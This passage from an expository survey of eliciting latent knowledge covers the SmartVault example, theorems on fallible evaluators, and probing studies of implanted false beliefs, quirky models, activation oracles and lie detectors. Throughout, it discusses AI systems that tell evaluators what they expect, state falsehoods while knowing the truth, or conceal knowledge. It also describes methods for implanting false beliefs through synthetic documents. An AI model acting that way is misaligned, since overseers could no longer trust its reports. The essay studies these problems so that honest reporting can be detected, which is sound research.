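If all 10 fakes leave the predictor in exactly the state that a real diamond would, 900 diamonds and 10 fakes share a group. The minimum number of errors is then 10, and no reporter can make fewer errors than the translator.

In the earlier example with the pedestal sensor, the predictor ignores a reading that is two grams too high for 4 of the fakes and 1 real diamond. Of the 5 runs with a high reading, 4 are fakes, and of the other 905, 6 are fakes. The minimum number of errors falls to 1 + 6 = 7. A reporter that says "no diamond" whenever the reading is high reaches this minimum. It makes three fewer errors than the translator, although it raises a false alarm on the real diamond with the high reading.

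In practice, hardly any two runs would leave a large network in exactly the same state, so a flexible enough reporter could memorise the 10 fooled runs by details such as the time of day or a smudge on the lens, and make no errors in training. Testers could expose this reporter with new runs, where memorising doesn't help, but new runs wouldn't expose the reporter that uses the sensor, because it does give more true answers than the translator.

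Both situations occur in language models. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half of them did, but the model said "yes" every time. Yet a probe trained on the model's internal activity ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96 per cent of the time. Most of this information was also present in the model's output scores for "yes" and "no", and moving the threshold between them raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

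They also asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the probe ranked only 58 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model had apparently not computed the answer, so the probe had almost nothing to detect.

### Best inference in human terms

Even when no evidence is neglected, the operator's labels also fit reporters other than the translator. Christiano and colleagues describe one that starts from the plan and the predicted video, as the human simulator does, but then makes the best inference it can using human concepts. It resembles an observer who checks for all hundred flaws and so discovers that the plan exploits number 9.

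They argue that this reporter errs only where the predictor does. If the predictor foresees that the camera will show nothing wrong *because* of flaw 9, it must have identified the flaw. The operator is human, so human concepts can describe the flaw, and a reporter that reasons well enough with those concepts will find it too. When a trick fools the predictor, the reporter and the translator both get the answer wrong. Each loses 10 marks in the 1,000 runs, and the translator never outscores the reporter in any run.

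With the heavy fakes, this reporter can even score better than the translator. People can easily understand that a stone weighs two grams too much. If the reporter also receives the sensor readings, careful inference in human terms leads it to say "no diamond" in the 5 runs with a high reading. It then loses only 7 marks while the translator loses 10, so training prefers the wrong reporter.

The danger comes later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on something people don't understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The translator would report the tampering, but inference in human terms would miss it. An operator can't label such attacks unless they discover one by chance.

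Giving the operator AI assistants would widen the range of attacks that people could stage and label. But the reporter could then reason with the wider set of concepts, and would still fail on anything outside it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that something might always remain outside it, because training a network may take fewer resources than making the same discoveries through research that people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

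### When the label is wrong and the predictor is right

If the labels come from people who only watch the video, the human simulator gets full marks. The direct translator loses marks on the 30 hidden thefts that the predictor recognises, but not on the 10 runs in which the predictor is fooled.

The table shows how many marks each reporter loses in 1,000 runs. The last column uses imaginary labels that state the predictor's view, right or wrong.

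| Reporter | Labels from people watching the video | Labels from the operator | Labels for the predictor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Direct translator | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Best inference in human terms, from the plan and video | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Best inference in human terms, with the sensor as well | 35 | 7 | 5 |

Villuri and colleagues show how mistaken labels can mislead researchers. They had models write conclusions and labeled each one right or wrong by its overlap with expected keywords. Probes seemed to find an internal signal of correctness, but ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted the labels slightly better. The labels partly measured what an answer looked like, so anything that tracked its appearance could score well.

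Christiano and colleagues propose several remedies for label errors, including a more forgiving loss. For each answer A, the training procedure generates an alternative A′. A gets a loss of 1 if people judge it unambiguously worse than A′ and 0 otherwise, so it isn't penalized when people aren't sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues expect that with nearly perfect labels, an honest answer would never be unambiguously worse than an alternative. That is too optimistic when the predictor is fooled. If the predictor thinks the diamond is still there but the operator knows it has gone, the translator's honest answer, "diamond", is plainly worse than "no diamond" and still gets a loss of 1.

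Another limitation they recognise is that one forecast is rarely *unambiguously* worse than another. If the diamond stays, someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance of staying may just have been unlucky. They would get round this by drawing one definite scenario from the predictor's probabilities and asking the reporter about that.

Christiano and colleagues would also train AI critics to point out how a label might be wrong. In a hidden theft, a critic might mention that the plan feeds the camera an old recording, and the person would then withhold the label. If critics managed this in all 30 cases, the human simulator and the translator would tie on the remaining 970 runs. Christiano and colleagues have in mind an error rate of perhaps one in a billion, and don't think this would take extraordinary confidence. They concede that a very sophisticated critic might talk people out of any label,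 and hope that techniques such as debate between AIs would prevent this. But critics can't help the translator in the fooled runs, because the operator's labels there are correct.

The last remedy is to look for outliers. If a few labelled runs decide whether training produces the human simulator or the translator, it may be possible to find them by calculating how much each run influences the reporter's answers in disputed cases. People could then check those labels more carefully or discard the runs. Checking would only confirm the operator's labels in the fooled runs. Discarding the fooled runs would give the translator a perfect score, but discarding the 40 runs the human simulator gets wrong would give the simulator a perfect score too. To know which runs to discard, the owner needs a reason other than the labels to prefer the translator.

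Christiano and colleagues accept this. They give data errors lower priority than finding a training method with an inductive bias towards the translator, meaning that it tends to choose the translator over other reporters that fit the labels equally well. Such a method could tolerate some errors. If 10,000 labelled runs were enough to learn the translator, the error rate would have to be well below 1 in 10,000. In the vault example, 1 in 100 of the translator's answers is marked wrong because the predictor is fooled, even though the operator never makes a mistake.

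### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training with an evaluator who may be wrong. The evaluator observes some facts, written paᴱ, and rewards the agent for giving the answer that those facts make most probable. If the question is about Y, the answer y earns a reward of 1 when, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr_M\*(Y = y | paᴱ) ≥ Pr_M\*(Y = ŷ | paᴱ),

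and otherwise earns 0. The probabilities come from the true model, M\*, so the evaluator may lack information but reasons perfectly from what it has. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. It is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator needn't be a person.

Both theorems concern agents that are *robustly capable* on a set of distributions, meaning that they earn the highest possible expected reward on every distribution in the set. Each distribution is a version of the environment, such as one with more thieves or a jammed sensor.

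By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, for some question and some training distribution, the agent's observations make one answer most likely to be true and a different answer most likely to be what the evaluator believes. The environment must meet the same restrictions as in Theorem 4.1, which covers when capable agents are both honest and truthful.

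The 30 hidden thefts meet the definition when people label them from the video. Given the evidence about the plan, the diamond is most likely gone but the label is most likely "diamond", so the agent gets more reward for saying "diamond". Random mistakes don't have this effect. If people correctly wrote "no diamond" in 80 per cent of such runs and made unpredictable mistakes in the rest, "no diamond" would still get the most reward on average.

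The theorem doesn't cover runs in which the agent is fooled but the evaluator, an operator who labels correctly, is not. If the fake is perfect, "diamond" is both the most likely fact and the most likely label given what the agent can observe. Honesty is therefore still the best policy, even though an honest answer is sometimes marked wrong.

The agent in the theorem would handle the heavy fakes differently from the vault's AI. A robustly capable agent would learn that a high reading means a theft four times out of five, so after a high reading it would believe the diamond was gone, and its honest answer would be "no diamond". In the vault, training the reporter can correct the answer while the predictor still ignores the sensor.

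Theorem 5.2 applies even if every evaluation during training is correct. It has three conditions:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but does make some on at least one other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The same policies are best for both goals throughout training, so an agent with either goal gets a perfect score. On the distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, the best answers for the two goals differ.

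A strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either of them. This is a strong assumption, and the theorem depends mostly on it. An evaluation simulator is a robustly capable agent, so a strategy that might output any such agent might output an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this.

The assumption of indifference excludes any strategy that developers know will favour some capable agents over others. A strategy isn't excluded just because it rejects agents that perform badly, since it could still be indifferent between those that perform well. But a penalty for complexity, an inspection of the agent's internal workings, or a well-understood tendency of the learning algorithm might be enough to exclude it. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can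 be guaranteed to produce an honest agent. This claim also needs the assumption of indifference, because a learning algorithm that receives feedback only on behaviour can still favour simple agents.

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a preference. Penalising complexity might favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is large enough, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of human reasoning. They also found counterexamples to several other penalties, including one on computation time, which they thought more promising.

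Harris and colleagues try to overcome the limits of a fallible evaluator by varying the quality of oversight during training and making the model's answers depend on that quality. After training, they ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. If this worked, a fooled model would still answer "diamond", because that would be its best guess at what an ideal evaluator believed. The owner would then learn the model's actual view. But if no ideal evaluator took part in the training, the model has to extrapolate and could do so in more than one way.

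### Reading the state or learning the task

A reporter that uses the sensor has learned from its labels something about diamonds that the predictor never concluded. Researchers have long had this worry about probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that a model represents a property, or only that the probe has learned the task.

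"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduced a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising which label goes with which word. The paper defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When identifying parts of speech from the language model ELMo, two kinds of probe were almost equally accurate but had very different selectivity.

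| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network could memorise almost anything, so its high accuracy says less about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) replied that the choice between reading the representation and learning the task is a false dichotomy. In their view, probing is meant to measure how much information a representation carries about a property, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They also proved that a model's representation of a sentence can't carry more information about the property than the sentence itself, because processing can't add information. They concluded that the field needed a clearer account of what makes information easy to extract.

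In the vault example, the predictor's state therefore holds no more information about the diamond than its inputs do. A powerful enough reporter could work everything out from the footage, the plan and the sensor, and measuring the information in its answers wouldn't show that it had ignored the predictor's conclusions. This matters a lot if the owner wants to know what the predictor believes, rather than only measure information.

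Control tasks are also harder to interpret than they first seemed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) nevertheless adapts the method to steps in a language model's reasoning, and all 50 of the main probes beat controls trained on shuffled labels. Such controls can expose a reporter that memorises, but they are less useful against one that follows the simple rule "say 'no diamond' if the reading is high", which even a linear probe could learn.

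Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, remove the correct answers from training. They reward a model at random and measure how much its performance improves. One version of the OLMo model started at 13.5 per cent on arithmetic problems and reached 80 per cent in its best run, although the average gain in that experiment was only 4.5 percentage points. Because the rewards were random, they can't have taught the model which answers were right. But the method measures what a model could become able to do with more training, while an owner wants to know what the predictor believes now.

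### Labels for the predictor's own view

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small language model three-digit sums and selected a set of them, half of which it had got wrong. They trained some probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and others to predict the first digit of the correct answer. Both kinds were over 90 per cent accurate in the later layers. They were trained on the same internal states, so only the labels determined whether a probe reported the model's answer or the correct one.

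Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes for the correct answer were doing the addition themselves. Probes in an early layer could already read the numbers to be added, but only probes in later layers could predict the sum accurately. They concluded that the probes were probably refining partial, noisy information about the result rather than adding the numbers. So these probes may be partly reading the model and partly improving on it, as a reporter that uses the pedestal sensor does.

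Labelling the model's own answers took no extra work, because the model had written them down. The vault's predictor outputs only a video, which looks the same whether the predictor mistook a fake diamond for a real one or recognised the fake. To label a run "diamond" because the predictor was fooled, somebody would already have to know that it was fooled, which is what the owner wanted a reporter to find out.

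An owner could get some of these labels by asking the predictor for further forecasts. If the predictor expects the jeweller's lamp to turn green, "diamond" is a reasonable label for what it believes. But a reporter trained on such labels might learn to report the forecast for the lamp. It would then be wrong whenever the predictor expected a thief to tamper with the lamp.

Even perfect labels for the predictor's view wouldn't be enough if they covered only the 1,000 runs. In the table, the translator ties with best inference in human terms because people can understand every trick that the predictor recognises in those runs. To separate the two, the labels would have to include both runs in which the predictor recognises a theft by means that people have no concepts for and runs like those with the heavy fakes, in which it overlooks evidence that a person would use. People are least able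 to label the runs where the predictor understands more than they do. Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by building a model whose beliefs they choose in advance, so that they know the right label even when the belief is false.

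## Experiments in which belief and truth come apart

Researchers can choose a language model's beliefs in advance by teaching it something false. If the teaching works, a reporter's answers show whether it follows the model's belief or the truth. Suppose a model has learned that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. A direct translator would report 450°F, and a truth-teller would report 350°F.

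### Teaching a model something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 24 false facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were plausible, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. They compared three methods of teaching:

- *Prompting*: standing instructions that argue for the false fact, using the most persuasive of 20 versions.
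- *Editing*: a direct change to the weights associated with a particular fact.
- *Synthetic documents*: further training on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and the like, all set in a world where the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test how deeply the model held a belief, the researchers checked whether it used the belief in related tasks and kept it when challenged. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also had a second model argue against the belief and, in another test, told the model that its training had included something false. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false fact in related tasks, while editing mostly failed to. When challenged, the model abandoned the prompted beliefs but kept most of those from documents,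 except the more absurd ones.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's activity for true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and tested it on the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true *and* the real fact as false. After the model was trained on documents, the probe met this standard for most facts, except the most absurd. Its output therefore usually matched the model's mistaken belief rather than the truth, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a direct translator. The model presumably had the right answer to most of the general-knowledge questions, so the probe's training seldom penalised it for reporting a mistaken belief.

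But the probe gave much the same result for prompted claims, which the model abandoned when challenged. Slocum and colleagues take this to show that the model knew the claims were false. If they are right, the probe indicated beliefs that the model didn't have. It may detect something broader than belief, such as whether a claim is either true or supported by the surrounding text.

A second kind of probe gave the opposite result. Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not taught it. They trained a probe to separate true from false across 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed only the most plausible ones implanted through synthetic documents, namely all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five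 about slightly earlier events.

The labels for this second probe recorded the truth even where the model was mistaken, so the probe resembles the reporter that learns to use the pedestal sensor. Slocum and colleagues note that a model can represent two claims differently without disbelieving either. When they examined what the probe relied on, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe used this difference. If so, it detected a trace of how the model acquired the belief, which the model may never use.

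Sometimes a model may have no single belief for a probe to find. The model that learned the inverse cube law applies it when solving physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that states the law, it correctly identifies the law as false. A reporter that answered only "inverse cube" or only "inverse square" would leave out one of these two behaviours.

### Repeating a falsehood without believing it

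Two models can give the same false answer when only one of them is mistaken. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tried to produce such pairs with Qwen3.6-27B, using 12 recent events on which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. For one version, they told the model to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. In each case, they then trained a fresh copy of the model on the questions and the resulting answers, without the original prompt.

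Both copies then stated the falsehood. To see what each still believed, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truth probe and calculated

(mean score of true statements − mean score of implanted statements) / *s*,

where *s* is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive number means that the true version still scores higher inside the model. The copies that had learned from a coherent world mostly came out below zero, which suggests that they had adopted the false belief. Among the copies that had learned from the instruction to assert it, the number varied from fact to fact, and some still clearly favoured the truth.

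The probe scores also predicted emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Among the copies trained on instructed falsehoods, those that still believed the truth more strongly gave a larger share of misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 after leaving out one exception, a fact about Pluto. For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent-world copy was less misaligned than the instructed copy. A probe that responded only to surface wording would be unlikely to predict this so well. But 12 facts are limited evidence, and belief can't be the whole explanation, because copies with the same probe score differed in misalignment depending on how they had learned the falsehood.

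The same paper also shows that different measures of belief can disagree. After training on wrong answers to arithmetic problems, the model wrote wrong answers to new problems, but it still gave the right answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The truth probe became less able to distinguish wrong answers from true ones as the training answers became more wrong. The multiple-choice probabilities, if taken as the model's belief, suggest that it still knew the right answers, but the probe results make this less clear.

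*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) separated belief from truth by comparing two sets of false statements while models played 15 historical characters. The character being played would have accepted the statements in one set and rejected those in the other. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A reporter of truth should score both sets the same, while a reporter of the character's beliefs should score the first set higher.

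The probes consistently scored falsehoods that the character would have accepted higher than other falsehoods, but well below true statements. After light training on 300 answers in character, the accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 and true statements from the character's era scored 0.86, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The last row is for training on narrow, harmful data, and it uses different statements from the other rows. Its change in score covers only claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its other two figures also cover other topics.

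| Training | Change in probe score for false claims | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light training in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Deeper character training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe score less than half as much. An experimenter who relied only on behaviour would miss this difference. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. In their experiments, prompting the model to play a character barely changed what it represented as true, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts often reversed the probe's classification. This may be because a prompt that argues at length for one claim supports it more directly than a description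 of Darwin does.

A different kind of readout uses no truth labels. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts. A tag before each document stated its fact. They wanted a single model that would believe any new fact placed in the tag. If the tag says that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the model should give a mountain city's elevation when asked for that of Canada's capital. On simple questions about new facts, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

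To look for hidden doubts, Sutradhar and Roger used a method called a Jacobian lens to translate activity in the model's middle layers into words, then counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely for a false fact in the tag as for a true one. Because the count measures only signs that the model itself rejects a claim, it isn't biased toward the real facts.

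But a model can express no doubt without believing what it says. The trained model still backed down under repeated challenge more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also trained one version with a penalty for mentioning the tag, and acknowledge that this could teach a model not to mention the tag without making it believe anything. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it does.

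### Models that give wrong answers but know the right ones

The models in an earlier set of experiments aren't mistaken, though the experiments are often taken as a test of eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models from 8 base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, it should accept a sum for Bob only if the first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 25 = 47.

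Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. Their measure was how often a probe ranks a true answer above a false one. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained and tested on the truth with Alice. They express this as the proportion of the gap that the probe recovers:

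(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75 per cent before rounding. On questions of all difficulties the figure was 89 per cent. The probes worked best in the middle layers, while in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output and repeated Bob's errors.

The quirky-model result is good evidence that a probe can recover an answer that a model has but doesn't give, as in the 30 hidden thefts that the predictor recognises. It can't show what the probe would do in the 10 runs where a fake fools the predictor. The quirky model still contains the right answer, so a direct translator and a truth-teller would agree on every question. Mallen and colleagues define the aim as finding patterns that track the true state of the world, which fits a study where the model knows that state. In some of their tasks, the answer counted as wrong may even be true, because the question is whether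 Bob *thinks* a city is the capital of its region, and he may think so.

Later tests often have the same limitation. *MechELK* (2026) scores a method by how often the answer it elicits matches the truth. One of its question sets is TruthfulQA, 817 questions chosen because models trained on human writing tend to answer them with common falsehoods. If a model actually believes one of those falsehoods, a method that correctly reports the belief is marked wrong.

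*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) comes closer to measuring belief. It asks a model each question five times in its normal role as an assistant and treats a consistent answer as the model's "default belief". It then discards every question on which that answer is wrong, which is reasonable because it is testing whether a detector can recover something the model demonstrably knows. But the discarded questions are the ones that could distinguish a reporter that outputs the model's beliefs from one that outputs the truth. Researchers could keep these questions and use the model's consistent answers as the labels.

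### What the implanted belief is about

In the cake experiment, the experimenters decided what the false belief was about. They wrote a sentence about cakes, interpreted the model's answers as sentences about cakes, and called the belief false because real cakes bake at 350°F. But the model learned by predicting documents, and every document on the subject gave the temperature as 450°F. A state meaning "texts give the temperature as 450°F" would have lowered the loss just as well and would have been true of the documents. If training history determines content, this case is like the vault without a jeweller, where nothing in training ever counts against the fake.

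The tasks about ovens and budgets give a partial answer by showing that the model reasons from the claim rather than merely repeating it. The simplest explanation is that it has a belief about baking. The other is that it is predicting what texts from a world of hotter ovens would contain. That explanation is less natural, but more questions about ovens couldn't rule it out, because everything the model produces is text.

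The experiments bear more directly on what a high probe score means. It could mean that the model takes a statement to be true, or only that either the model takes it to be true or the surrounding text supports it. These two readings predict different scores for a prompted falsehood that the model gives up under challenge. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe gave such claims high scores, which favours the second reading. Sturgeon and colleagues' paired falsehoods rule out a third reading, on which the score depends only on whether a statement is true.

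None of these experiments tests whether a state means "diamond" or "a diamond or a convincing fake". To test this, researchers could train two copies of a small video predictor on scenes with real and fake diamonds, and include a jeweller's lamp in only one copy's training videos. They could then have both copies predict the result of another test, such as scratching the stone, and see whether training with the lamp had changed how the state affects the predictions. The result would matter to theories that base a state's content on training history or later use, but it would not settle the question for someone who, like Egan, thinks the choice of content depends on what we want to explain.

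### Models that describe another model's activity

Unlike a probe, which answers one fixed question, a reporter for the vault has to answer many. The closest existing systems are language models trained to describe another model's activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took activity from inside a target model, inserted it into a copy of the same model, and trained the copy, or oracle, to answer questions about it in ordinary language. They used four target models and about a million training examples. The oracle was trained to answer questions about the target's standing instructions, predict the words before or after the activity, and answer yes-or-no questions, including "Is this statement true?".

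If the labels for that last question record the facts, they penalise the oracle for reporting the target's mistaken beliefs, as the operator's labels do in the vault example. The oracle also has its own knowledge of the world, which may be enough to answer correctly without using the target's beliefs.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether such descriptions contain anything that comes only from the target. On standard tests of extracting features from activity, a model that saw only the original text matched or beat the describers. In another experiment, one model was trained to reconstruct the input text from the activity, and a second model answered from the reconstruction. If this works as well as the describer, the describer may also be recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. In the vault, a reporter that worked this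 way would recover the footage and give its own conclusions about it, which is close to what the human simulator does.

Ruling this out requires an answer that is missing from both the text and the describer's knowledge. The paper introduced a test called PersonaQA, in which researchers train the target on invented people and then record its activity on a prompt that gives only a name. The describers it tested did little better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version with 100 people and six facts about each, such as a favourite food. Their oracles, trained only on the original models, answered about 14 per cent of open questions correctly for three open models, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle answered 35 per cent correctly.

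A little information therefore does come from the target. The low scores may be partly due to the targets themselves. The trained models answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the invented people, but did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions. If a target can answer an open question about a fact but not reliably a yes-or-no question about it, it is hard to say what a perfect oracle should report.

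Since the people are invented, PersonaQA also contains no conflict between belief and truth. The cake model would provide one, because an oracle that had learned from its own training that cakes bake at 350°F would have to report 450°F to describe that model correctly. Another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests comes closer to this. Each target model treats every user as belonging to one gender but denies knowing the user's gender, and the oracle's answer counts as correct if it names the gender the target assumes, regardless of the user's actual gender. An oracle with narrower training reached 91 per cent on this test with its best training setting and 65 per cent with the next best. The targets were the same both times, so much of the result depended on the oracle.

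Oracles also give little warning when they are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess, because nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives an example of an oracle stating 100 per cent confidence in each of two answers. Making the oracle choose from 20 candidate words raised accuracy, more than doubling it in some cases, and gave the most useful measure of confidence. However, an owner can do this only if they already know the candidates.

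In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) proposed training two models together. One describes a target model's activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both are rewarded according to how close the rebuilt activations are to the originals, so descriptions aren't rewarded for being true of the world. In the vault example, this removes the penalty for reporting a mistaken belief. When the predictor has been fooled, "The predictor expects a diamond" is a good description if it helps to rebuild the predictor's activations.

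However, it does not solve the disjunction problem, because the second model can rebuild the diamond state whichever meaning we give the word "diamond". The word may not even be close to accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested such pairs in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known, and found that they consistently develop private codes, in which false wording helps the second model rebuild the activity.

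Training can also bias the descriptions towards the input text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the describer first learns from Claude's summaries of the preceding text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study which found that publicly released versions largely summarise the input and rely heavily on invented quotations from it.

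Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided some of this by describing the difference between two models on the same input: an original model and one that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models they tried. Subtracting the original removes much of what the two models share, including the input text. This might also work well on an implanted belief, because the difference between the cake model and the original should contain 450 but not the describer's own 350. However, the method needs a copy of the model from before it went wrong, and no such copy exists for a predictor that has always missed a certain trick.

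### Inferring beliefs from many answers

Other researchers infer a model's beliefs from what it says and chooses, not from its internals. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the MASK benchmark, which has more than 1,500 examples, first elicits what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise, for example by asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Comparing the two answers measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

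This is the right design for separating a lying model from a mistaken one, provided that the answer to the neutral question gives the model's actual belief. A model that always told people what they expected to hear would do so there too, and MASK would record that answer as the model's belief. In one of its six categories, MASK doesn't ask for the model's belief, because the facts are in the standing instructions, and it assumes that the model believes them.

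Asking a model a question may also create the answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have chosen a secret. Researchers interrupted the game at different points to ask what the secret was, and when the answers drifted, they concluded that the model's belief was changing. The paper argues that the model may not have settled on a secret before being asked, in which case its answer would show only what it favoured at that moment. Cooney and colleagues accept that different beliefs can produce identical behaviour, and recommend checking that a belief persists across contexts, using methods that don't change it.

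Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put this advice into practice on a large scale. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then looked for a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, that would account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, their model is

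logit Pr(*a* = yes | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*). The constants α and β are the same for every case, so only *z* can reflect what the model thinks about a particular player.

For example, suppose *z* is 0.25 for some player. The model should accept a bet that wins 4 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 otherwise, because that bet is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. It should refuse a bet that wins only 2 points, which is worth taking only above 33 per cent. Its votes and its assessment of the player's guilt should also match a probability of 25 per cent, whether or not the player is the werewolf.

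To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for the weakest. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which supports benchmarks such as MASK that rely on asking. But beliefs also changed as a model reasoned. When Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on the line of reasoning they had followed.

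The calculation of *z* doesn't use the right answer, so a confident mistake counts as a belief like any other. This makes *z* one of the clearest ways to measure belief separately from truth, but using it means assuming that we know what the belief is about. The researchers chose the subject, "this player is the werewolf", and every question referred to it in English. If a model's answers instead depended on how guilty the player would look to a human reader, a single number could predict them equally well.

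*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses the facts in a different way, to check whether a stated belief is complete. If a model reports all that it believes, its actions should tell an observer nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

I(A; θ | p) = 0,

where A is the action, θ the outcome, p the stated probability, and I the information that A gives about θ once p is known. A model that hides knowledge should fail this test if it acts on that knowledge. A model that is sincerely mistaken can pass, because its actions follow from the same mistake as its report. The test could therefore tell concealment from error without anyone having to read the model's internal states. It wouldn't help in the SmartVault, where the planner acts only on the forecast video, so its choices contain no trace of the thefts that the human simulator leaves out.

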